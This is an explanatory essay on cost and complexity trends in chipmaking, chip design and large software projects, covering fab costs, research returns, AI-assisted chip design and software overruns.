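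Cost per unit of capacity is a fairer measure, and TSMC's Arizona site allows a rough comparison between two generations. The first phase, for 5nm chips, was to cost $12 billion to $13 billion and process 20,000 wafers a month. Adding a 3nm phase raised the total to $40 billion and 50,000 wafers a month, so the 3nm phase accounts for $27 billion to $28 billion and 30,000 wafers. Patel and Ahmad calculate that spending per unit of capacity rose by 38% to 55%. That is close to the 57% per generation that Johnstone found for fighters, although his figure excludes inflation.

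### What a transistor costs

Rock's law and Moore's law together imply that transistors get cheaper. Suppose a fab costs $1 billion and makes ten million chips a year with 100 million transistors each. Four years later, a new fab costs $2 billion and makes the same number of chips with 400 million transistors each, so the capital cost per transistor has halved. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) made a similar argument when people feared that expensive fabs would end Moore's law.

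This depends on the fab selling all those chips. Fighter orders shrank as prices rose, but demand for chips grew enormously, and the industry reorganised to keep its fabs full. Companies such as TSMC began making chips for many designers at once, which spread the cost of each fab over more customers, according to ICLE. Simon-Kucher reports that the number of companies at the leading edge fell from a dozen in 2000 to three in 2026.

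Analysts disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Milind Shah of Google presented an analysis showing that cost per transistor used to fall by about 30% each generation but stopped falling at 28nm, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012 (Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*). Patel and Ahmad put the slowdown later. They estimate that, in the best case, moving from 5nm to 3nm fit 56% more transistors on a wafer that cost 35% more, or about 15% more transistors per dollar. They call this the weakest improvement in more than 50 years, which conflicts with Shah's analysis that there has been no improvement since 28nm.

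In both analyses, the gains have become small. Patel and Ahmad expected most chips to gain only about 30% in density at 3nm, which would leave cost per transistor flat or slightly higher. One reason is that memory cells take up a lot of space on chips, and the cells in TSMC's main 3nm process are the same size as those at 5nm.

Most reports agree that a wafer of the newest generation, 2nm, costs about $30,000, but they disagree about the cost of a 3nm wafer. Fudzilla's *TSMC hikes wafer prices and kills cheap transistors* (2025) puts it at around $20,000. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, reports a 66% increase from 3nm to 2nm, which implies about $18,000 for 3nm. PhoneArena cites a report that 3nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000. The last column below assumes that density rises by 30%, as it did for typical chips at 3nm.

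| Source | 3nm wafer | Price rise at 2nm | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | about $18,000 | 66% | up 28% |
| Fudzilla | about $20,000 | 50% | up 15% |
| PhoneArena | $25,000 to $27,000 | 11% to 20% | down 8% to 15% |

Cost per transistor may have risen or fallen at 2nm, depending on which press report is right. The reported figures are prices, which include TSMC's profit, and a company with only two rivals can raise its prices faster than its costs rise. The next generation could cost up to $45,000 a wafer, according to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*.

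Even when the cost per transistor stays constant, each new generation gives buyers transistors that are faster or use less power. TSMC said its 5nm process would cut power use by 30% at the same speed. But designing a chip also costs more with each generation, so many designers now use the latest process for only part of a chip and older ones for the rest.

### How much research Moore's law required

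Fab costs and wafer prices do not show how much research went into each improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It studied chips, crops, medicine and companies, and found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of chip research as the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip, assumed to be a steady 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. For input, it adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by this number.

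Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor density kept growing at a constant rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) repeats the 18-fold figure. Readers often take this figure as evidence that research has steeply diminishing returns.

But the returns to research effort (r) for chips are very high, even though research productivity fell 18-fold in those 43 years. Density doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while annual research effort doubled only about four times. If effort had already been growing steadily for a long time, cumulative effort grew at the same rate as annual effort, so r is about 5.

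Bloom and colleagues' own estimate of idea difficulty (β) agrees. It is 0.2, the 7% annual fall in research productivity divided by the 35% annual growth in density. They assume no duplication of research (λ = 1), so r = λ/β = 5. Each doubling of density then requires only about 15% more research effort to maintain the same growth rate.

Their result for the American economy as a whole is very different. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which gives a β of 3.4 and an r of about 0.3. To keep growth steady, research effort has to rise more than tenfold each time the economy's productivity doubles. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives an r of 0.32 from the published version of this result and 0.25 from its own replication.

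Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the wider economy, even though a given amount of progress made new ideas harder to find by much less in chips. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research and used up the easier ideas sooner.

The result for chips does not depend much on which research one counts.

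| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the share of each company's research that matches its share of chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel's figure is misleadingly low. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects the company's own growth.

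The returns are probably this high because a chip repeats a few structures billions of times. When engineers find a way to shrink one kind of transistor, they can shrink every copy. A fighter jet has many different parts, and improving one usually doesn't improve the others.

### How far to trust an r of 5

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring r, identifies a serious weakness in the calculation. It works only if extra research speeds up progress, meaning that λ is well above zero. Bloom and colleagues assume this, but their data can't confirm it. Density and research spending both rose smoothly for decades, which could also have happened if density grew at 35% a year for some other reason while companies spent more on research as they became richer. If λ is well above zero, though, its exact value has little effect on r. With λ at 0.5, the same growth rates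 give a β of 0.1, and r is still 5.

The choice of transistor density as the measure of progress matters more, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness grew only as the fifth root of density, r would be about 1. Estimates of r for AI software usually measure progress by efficiency, which is more directly linked to research capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same comparison of growth rates to AI, counting both computing and human researchers as research effort.

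Research spending also excludes the cost of fabs, which were needed to make the denser chips. If we use the cost of one fab as the input instead, the equivalent of r is 2, because under Rock's law and Moore's law, transistor counts double twice each time fab cost doubles. This is only a rough check, because the number of fabs changed too, but it suggests that including capital would lower the returns considerably, but not below 1.

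Returns have probably fallen since 2014, when the data end. TSMC's main 3nm process was due to enter high-volume production more than three years after 5nm and gave typical chips about 30% more density, or about 9% a year. If research effort kept growing at 6.8% a year, r for that step was only about 1.3, or about 2.2 for chips that gained the full 56% in density. One generation is too little to establish a trend, but one would expect returns to fall as transistors approach physical limits.

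### What more researchers cannot speed up

A new manufacturing process is of little use until someone builds a fab for it. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says a typical fab costs about $10 billion, contains 1,200 major machines and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to complete.

TSMC can build fabs much faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. It announced its 5nm fab in Taiwan in early 2018 and was producing in high volume by early 2020. It decided to build in Arizona in 2020 and reported results from early production there in October 2024. Part of the difference is that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets time limits on some approvals. In Arizona, TSMC also had to bring in construction partners from Taiwan and still relies heavily on suppliers in Asia.

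Once a chip factory is built, it needs machines. ASML sold 44 EUV systems in 2024, up only slightly from about 40 in 2021, although it had promised for years to increase production.

Once the machines are running, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They change a step, process some wafers and test the results, but a wafer takes months to go through all the steps. Better analysis can reduce the number of these trials without making each one much faster. TSMC missed its usual two-year cycle with its first 3nm process, and the yields were so poor that the company developed a second version, which used EUV light on 19 layers instead of 25.

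Experience from one fab helps at the next. In late 2024, TSMC said early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than in comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that the process had already been in production in Taiwan for more than two years, and that Arizona was making mostly small chips, which are easier to make without defects. However, TSMC's first American fab, set up in the 1990s, took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20% to 25% below those in Taiwan on identical products.

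The AI boom has tested how far money can speed up chipmaking. According to TechNode, TSMC said in April 2026 that it was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity, with five 2nm fabs starting to ramp up production that year. TSMC also said that 2nm yields were improving faster than 3nm yields had, even though the 2nm transistor is more complex. A company with enough money can therefore build many fabs at once and may learn faster from them.

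The wait for each new generation has nevertheless grown. TSMC's 5nm process was in high-volume production by early 2020, 3nm entered production in late 2022 and 2nm in late 2025. Each gap was about three years, compared with the usual two. A software intelligence explosion would run on existing chips, so these delays would mainly affect how quickly AI developers could add more.

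## Chip design: automation and the cost of checking

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Large chips now have tens of billions, yet companies still develop a new one in roughly two to three years. Nathan Wiedenman, who helped run DARPA's vehicle programme, told Federal News Network (2015) that electronic design automation, software that does much of the detailed work of designing a chip, had helped keep the product cycle at 24 to 36 months. This software was the model for META. DARPA made the same argument about automation with its chart of flat chip design schedules.

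### From drawing transistors to describing behaviour

Engineers at first drew every transistor by hand. Four changes let each of them handle far more:

1. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as storing a bit or combining two signals. Engineers design and measure each cell once, and software then places and wires up millions of copies.
2. Synthesis software turns a written description of what a circuit should do into a network of cells. An engineer can write one line that adds two numbers, and the software works out which cells to use. When a new manufacturing process arrives, much of the same description can go through the software again.
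3. Reusable blocks are larger finished designs, such as a processor core. Chip companies buy many of them from suppliers like Arm and take others from their own earlier chips.
4. Simulation lets engineers run test programs on the description before anyone manufactures the chip. Other tools check that signals arrive on time and that the layout obeys the factory's rules.

Cells and blocks saved labour and also cut the number of links an engineer has to think about at once. In McNerney and colleagues' model, fewer links mean a higher r, not just a one-off gain.

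This worked because digital parts affect one another in few ways. A signal counts as either 0 or 1, and each cell restores a slightly weak signal to full strength, so small electrical errors don't build up. A clock tells the circuit when to read its inputs, so a cell only has to finish before the next tick. An engineer who connects two cells needs to know little beyond their logic and delay. Aircraft parts have no equivalent protection from one another. A pump, for example, passes heat, vibration and electrical noise to nearby parts whatever its function.

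Chip design stayed difficult where this simplification fails, as it does for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves and are hard to automate. UC San Diego's *Accelerating Design Times for High-Performance Systems-on-Chip* (2016) reports that analog parts, customised circuits and the search for workable designs could take up half of all design and checking time. In a 2022 industry survey, nearly half of designs with fewer than a million logic gates (the basic circuits that combine signals) had to go back to the factory because of analog faults, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. Chips are also becoming a little more like aircraft, because companies now combine several in one package and, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, have to simulate physical effects between them.

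### Did design costs stay flat?

Costs rose even if schedules stayed level. The venture capital firm Sequoia gives average design costs for three generations in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*.

| Process | Cost of designing one chip | Change, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 7nm | $200 million to $250 million | |
| 5nm | $450 million to $500 million | up 111% |
| 3nm | $600 million to $650 million | up 32% |

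Sequoia has an interest in high cost figures because it has invested in Ricursive, which promises to make chip design faster. Its estimates are also hard to reconcile with what engineers report about their teams. Sequoia attributes 50% to 70% of the cost to labour. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, a 3nm chip takes 1,200 to 1,800 engineer-years. Yet in a survey by the design-tool company Siemens and Wilson Research Group, projects in the largest size class had an average of 34 engineers at their peak, or about 100 engineer-years over three years. Many of the surveyed chips are much smaller than a leading 3nm design, and Sequoia's figures may include software or describe only the biggest projects.

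Even if the figures are right, the latest increase in design cost roughly matches the increase in transistor density, which rose by 30% to 56% from 5nm to 3nm. For a chip of the same area, the design cost per transistor therefore stayed level or fell.

By 2016 DARPA itself was funding research to cut the design time for a custom military chip from about 160 weeks to 16. UC San Diego, which led one of the projects, said that design productivity was flat and costs were rising rapidly.

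Team sizes are better documented. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, gives the average peak team by size of design.

| Logic gates, excluding memory | Design engineers | Verification engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 million to 80 million | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Over 80 million | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The largest designs have at least 80 times as many gates as the smallest, but only three and a half times as many engineers. In Sinha and de Weck's experiment with molecule kits, by contrast, effort grew faster than complexity. Software and ready-made blocks account for much of the difference. The survey does not count the people who make that software and those blocks. Their industry had revenue of $5.75 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 12.7% from a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), a trade association.

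Most of the growth in chip design teams has been in verification engineers, who check the designs. Between 2007 and 2020, their average number on a project rose from 4.8 to 11.4, while the number of design engineers rose from 7.8 to 10.3. Some processor projects have five verification engineers for every designer, according to Siemens' *Part 8*, and designers themselves spent 49% of their time on verification in 2022. On a team with equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of all engineering time would therefore go to verification. Automation has reduced the work of producing a design much more than the work of checking it.

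### Why possibilities outgrow parts

A circuit that stores n bits can be in 2^n states. Ten bits give 1,024 states, 20 bits give about a million, and 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a circuit that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

Engineers therefore test only a sample of the possible states. They run millions of partly random tests and measure which parts of the design the tests exercise. For some blocks they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds in every state. Proofs avoid the need to test states one by one, but they become much harder as blocks get larger, and they cover only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

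Clean interfaces don't fully solve this, because blocks still share memory, power and software. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that the finished product can fail even when every block has passed its tests and proofs. For example, power-saving software might switch off one block while another is waiting for a response from it. Each block would be correct on its own, so the fault would appear only when they ran together with that software.

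### Few chips work the first time

The Siemens and Wilson survey dates back to 2007. Its best-known measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. The other projects need at least one respin, in which engineers correct the design and the factory makes it again.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The figures below are for ordinary chips. The 2020 figures for first-silicon success come from Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, and the 2026 figures come from Verification Academy.

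| Survey | Right at first manufacture | On schedule or early |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 30% | 33% |
| 2016 | about 30% | 31% |
| 2020 | 32% | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% | 34% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 25% |
| 2026 | 5% | less than half |

Wiedenman had credited chip designers with designs that were "correct-by-construction", but even in the good years about 70% of chips needed a respin.

Part of the later decline may reflect a change in who answered the survey. Until 2022 Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, and since 2024 it has used a company that supplies qualified respondents. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons across that change. But the falls from 32% to 24% and from 14.4% to 5% each happened under a single method. Five per cent of 320 people is only 16, but the margin of error is about two and a half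 percentage points, which is too small to explain the latest fall.

The cause is less clear. Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, writes in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that the data do not show that any single factor is responsible. He thinks the kind of complexity has changed, with more processors, more software and more interactions between them. Siemens sells verification tools, so this conclusion also suits the company.

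Other explanations for the decline have little to do with how hard a given chip is to design. The decline is especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. A manager at the design-tool company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a respin isn't always a failure. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* adds that there are too few leading-edge designs to explain the decline.

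Verification's share of project time fell from 57% in 2014 to 56% in 2020 and 49% in 2026. Companies hired more people to check designs, but more faults still reached the factory. A complexity penalty in checking would produce this pattern, but so would inexperienced teams and rushed projects.

### Google's layout method

The best-known attempt to automate another step with AI is AlphaChip, which Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues developed at Google in 2020. It does floor planning, which means deciding where the large blocks of a chip should go. Bad positions lead to long wires, which make the chip slower and waste power.

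AlphaChip places one block at a time on a grid. When all the blocks are placed, other software positions the small cells around them and scores the layout, mainly on estimated wire length and congestion. The score is the reward, and over many attempts AlphaChip learns which placements lead to good layouts. Training on earlier chips first gives it a head start on a new one.

In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that Google's AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the method as far as they could from public information. In 2023 they reported that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. They also found that AlphaChip benefited from starting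 positions supplied by commercial software. Igor Markov, of the design-tool company Synopsys, separately argued that the *Nature* paper had left out important details and that outsiders could not check results on Google's private designs.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* looked into the complaints and published an addendum, but did not retract the original paper.

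The reply gives good reason to doubt that the San Diego tests showed AlphaChip at its best, but it does not include the public comparison with the best commercial tools on modern chips that the critics most wanted. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* reports that Google has used AlphaChip for four generations of its TPU AI chips. The layouts were therefore good enough to manufacture, but other tools might have done as well or better.

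Sequoia says AlphaChip cut floor planning from months to hours. If floor planning took three months of a two-year project and no other work could happen during that time, this would shorten the whole project by about an eighth. The real saving is probably smaller, because other work continues in parallel.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design the chips that run AI. In January 2026, less than two months after its launch, it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion (SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*). Its main public release since then is a language model rather than a chip. The model, Ripple-65B Preview, is a general-purpose version of the one behind the company's design platform, according to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*.

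### Chips designed by AI agents

AI agents can now do much more than floor planning. In *Design Conductor* (March 2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin report that their agent turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, without human help. The processor is simple, and they rate it about as fast as an old low-end Intel laptop chip. According to a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026), a later version of the agent took 80 hours to build an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models.

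The table compares four prominent designs.

| Design | What people contributed | Time | Stage reached | Who reported the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a processor | 219-word specification | 12 hours | finished layout | its developers |
| Redwood, an AI accelerator | specification by two architects | under two weeks | running on an FPGA | its developers |
| Frostbite, a processor | choice of 25 test programs | no figure | tests before manufacture | its developers |
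| Jalapeño, an AI accelerator | most of the work, as far as is known | nine months | manufactured | outside analysts |

The start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood in August 2026 and called it fully verified. Testing a design on an FPGA provides stronger evidence than simulation because an FPGA is real hardware, but an FPGA runs more slowly than a finished chip and can't reveal faults in the final layout.

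According to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite, from the same company, delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor. The agents could tune the design on ten of the 25 test programs (TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*). On the other 15, the ratio was 3.83. The design therefore also works well on programs the agents couldn't tune it on, though the 4.59 figure somewhat overstates its advantage there.

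Other projects kept people more involved. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote and checked the processor. They logged 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and four runs on the physical board, so they too did most of their checking in software and used the hardware only for a few selected designs.

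The agents still fail at harder tasks most of the time. Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a deliberately difficult chip design benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% (The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*). Commercial products are still arriving, and Synopsys plans to make a set of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

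Checking would be the most valuable step to automate. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Executives on a panel in Munich agreed that AI should make verification engineers faster but never replace them (Braun, *KI darf in der Chip-Verifikation nie das letzte Wort haben*).

Tests are a weaker check on a chip design when the same AI system writes both, because it can misread the specification the same way twice and the design will still pass. A manager at Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins come from design errors caused by changes in the specification. An agent could run far more tests than people do and still miss errors of that kind.

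### What the loop has gained so far

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, comes closest to having AI design the chips that run AI. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom and says its models sped up "parts of" the work. TSMC manufactures it on a 3nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Shan, Xie, Nanos and colleagues (2026) tested it in OpenAI's labs and found it industry-leading, which is rare for a company's first chip.

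OpenAI says the Jalapeño chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Either figure is below the 18 to 36 months that Sequoia gives for leading-edge chips. But nobody has published an estimate of how much time AI saved, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively the companies had used it. Broadcom's experience and the chip's single-purpose design may have mattered more than AI.

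According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Jalapeño runs finished models and isn't designed for training new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. The chip is still relevant to AI research because automated researchers are finished models too, and cheaper chips would make it possible to run more of them.

Manufacture, testing and deployment together now appear to take longer than design. Shan and colleagues put tape-out around the autumn of 2025. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that testing had begun, and planned to start serving customers with the chip later that year (Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*). The steps after design were therefore due to take about a year, compared with nine months for design. If AI had designed the chip instantly, the cycle would have shrunk from about 21 months to 12, less than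 a twofold gain.

Better checking could save more time than faster design on projects that would otherwise need several respins, because each respin sends new wafers through months of processing. Even a chip that works the first time has to go through the factory once, and no AI agent has yet shortened that step.

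## Large software projects run by people

Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, and software needs no raw materials or factory, so nearly all the cost of a large software project is the work of writing, checking and fixing code. If that cost grows faster than the program's size, the likely causes are the complexity of the code and the difficulty of coordinating the people who write it.

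### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks ran the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In a 1975 book he generalized this as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers produce little until they have learned the project, and experienced programmers have to stop work to teach them. A larger team also needs more coordination.

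A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and must spend half an hour a week with each colleague.

| People | Pairs | Hours each person spends coordinating | Hours left for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 29.5 | 630 |
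| 81 | 3,240 | 40 | 0 |

On these assumptions, 40 people get only 2.3 times as much done as 10, and beyond about 40 each recruit makes the team slower.

On real projects, most pairs of people have no reason to talk. If 100 people split into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams, there are 450 pairs within teams and 45 between leaders. The total is 495, a tenth of the 4,950 possible pairs. But the split works only if the code divides in the same way, so that one team's changes rarely affect another team's part. Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification.

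In the standard equation for research, coordination costs of this kind lower λ (duplication) but do not by themselves raise β (idea difficulty).

### How cost grows with size

The Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, estimates how much work a program will take from its size. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) documents the second version. Softstar Systems, which makes software based on the model, gives the main equation as

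effort = 2.94 × EAF × (size)^E

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. EAF adjusts for the project's circumstances. For an average project, EAF is 1 and the exponent E is 1.0997.

By this formula, a program of 10,000 lines takes about 37 person-months, and a program of a million lines takes about 5,850, or nearly 490 person-years. The larger program has 100 times as much code but takes 158 times as much effort, so each line takes 58% more effort. That is a modest increase for such a large difference in size. Doubling the code multiplies the effort by 2.14, whereas in Sinha and de Weck's experiment with molecule kits, doubling the complexity multiplied the build time by about 2.8.

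The exponent, E, also depends on how the project is run. According to *COCOMO Quick Reference*, E starts at 0.91 and rises with five ratings: how unfamiliar the task is, how rigid the requirements are, how many risks remain in the architecture, how badly the team works together and how immature its processes are. If all five are very poor, E is about 1.23, and 100 times as much code takes about 280 times the effort. E falls to about 0.97 when all five are very good, so large programs take slightly less effort per line than small ones.

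Walston and Felix estimated an exponent of 0.91 from IBM project data, according to *COCOMO*, a summary on the University of Pittsburgh's computer science site. By their formula, 100 times as much code takes only 66 times the effort. The estimates therefore differ on whether large programs take more effort per line than small ones.

Neither formula measures how useful the extra code is. If a program's usefulness grew in proportion to its length, COCOMO's average exponent would imply returns (r) of about 0.91. If a program needed four times as much code to become twice as useful, r would be about 0.45. The gap between these figures and an r well above 1 comes mostly from the amount of code needed, and very little from the penalty for size.

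### Overruns in 4,677 projects

COCOMO describes a typical project, but a few projects cost far more than expected. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 computing projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from companies. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of them.

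The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The gap comes from the 495 projects, about 11% of the total, that cost more than twice their estimates. In the most extreme case, a small workflow project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

An average can be very misleading for data like these. If 99 projects finish on budget and one costs 81 times its budget, the average cost is 1.8 times the budget, but no project's cost is close to that. A manager who adds 80% to every budget will usually have far too much money and occasionally far too little.

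Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that overruns above twice the estimate follow a power law, in which the chance that a project exceeds x times its estimate falls in proportion to x^(−1.3). Among projects that reach twice their estimates, about one in eight should therefore reach ten times and one in 20 should reach 20 times. With this exponent, the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite. Collecting more projects doesn't make the measured variance settle down, because one new extreme overrun can always change it greatly. Parts of the extreme tail fit an even slower decline, for which the mean is infinite too.

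The real record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and those firms may be better run than the rest. The sample also leaves out abandoned projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that links between components cause the extreme overruns, and they tested the idea with a simulation:

1. Create 300 components that should each cost one unit. About half have no links, most of the others have one to five, one has 25 and one has 75.
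2. Pick a component at random and add between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost.
3. Add the same overrun to every component that depends on it, then to every component that depends on those, and so on.
4. Add up the cost of the whole project.

Over 5,000 runs of the simulation, the largest overruns followed a power law with nearly the same steepness as in the real data. But the simulated power law began at about 29 times the planned cost, compared with twice the planned cost in the real data. The researchers also took the maximum overrun of 280 from the real data and assumed that trouble spreads at full strength. The simulation shows that links could produce a power law, but a badly written contract or an unrealistic estimate could also wreck a project.

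Size does not seem to be the cause, because small, medium and large projects had similar tails. Overruns also did not grow or shrink noticeably over the 13 years. These results don't rule out a complexity penalty, because planners may already have budgeted for it.

### What tangled code does to programmers

In an MIT thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity* (2013), Daniel Sturtevant studied whether complexity hindered software development at a single company. He measured how tightly the parts depended on one another in each of eight versions of the company's product, and compared this with the company's records of defects, programmers' output and staff turnover.

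He found that differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity, three times as many defects per line of code, and roughly ten times the staff turnover. A programmer who changes a tightly linked file has to work out what else the change will affect, including files that depend on that file only indirectly.

This is the most direct evidence of a complexity penalty in software, but it comes from one firm. The most tangled code may also do the hardest jobs, in which case programmers would work slowly on it even if it were well organized. The research group behind this approach also has a commercial interest, since its members founded Silverthread, a company that helps customers measure and repair their software architecture.

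Returns fall over time only if the code becomes more tangled as it improves and nobody reorganises it, so even halved productivity does not show that they fall.

### Does output per person fall in larger teams?

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed what. Researchers have used these records to test Brooks's law and have reached opposite conclusions.

For *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues assembled what they believed was the largest curated set of software projects for studying team size. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) re-examines that study and reports that, on each of several measures of productivity, output per person fell as teams grew.

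*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues instead that total output grows faster than the team. The title contrasts Aristotle's idea of a whole greater than its parts with the Ringelmann effect, the finding that people contribute less as their group grows. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of projects. One side studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 active developers each, while the other sampled projects at random and so included many small ones.

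Team size seems to affect how much each contributor produces. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues in which output grew faster than the team in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect weakened once a team had more than ten members. Projects also did better when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally.

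That last pattern makes averages hard to interpret. A core team can write up to 90% of an open-source project's code. If five core developers write 90% of it and 45 occasional contributors write the rest, average output per person is about a ninth of the average core developer's, even though the occasional contributors may not have slowed anyone down.

Falling output per person is also a weaker result than Brooks's law. If a team doubles and each member produces 20% less, total output still rises 60%, so λ is about 0.68. None of these studies shows that ordinary projects get less done in total when they grow.

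### The F-35's software

The F-35 fighter is undergoing a large and badly delayed software upgrade. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) replaces the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays, and adapts its software to run on them. Block 4 adds capabilities such as new weapons and better electronic warfare, and many of these depend on TR-3.

Most of the figures below come from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). TR-3's original cost comes from The Edge Singapore, its original date from Defense One (2025), and the current number of capabilities from *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026), the F-35 programme head's Senate testimony.

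| | Original plan | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| TR-3 cost | $712 million | $1.9 billion |
| TR-3 ready for combat | April 2023 | 2026 |
| Block 4 cost | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion (2021 estimate) |
| Block 4 capabilities | 66 | 55 |
| Block 4 complete | 2026 | 2031 at the earliest |

The Pentagon had still not updated the Block 4 estimate when GAO reported in September 2025, so the true cost may be higher.

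TR-3's software was supposed to reproduce the old software's functions on the new computers, but test pilots found that it did not start up reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays had faults. To make it more stable, the programme switched off some combat functions that already worked on older aircraft. The Pentagon refused new jets for about a year, then in July 2024 began to accept aircraft that were fit only for training. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of them and was withholding about $5 million on each.

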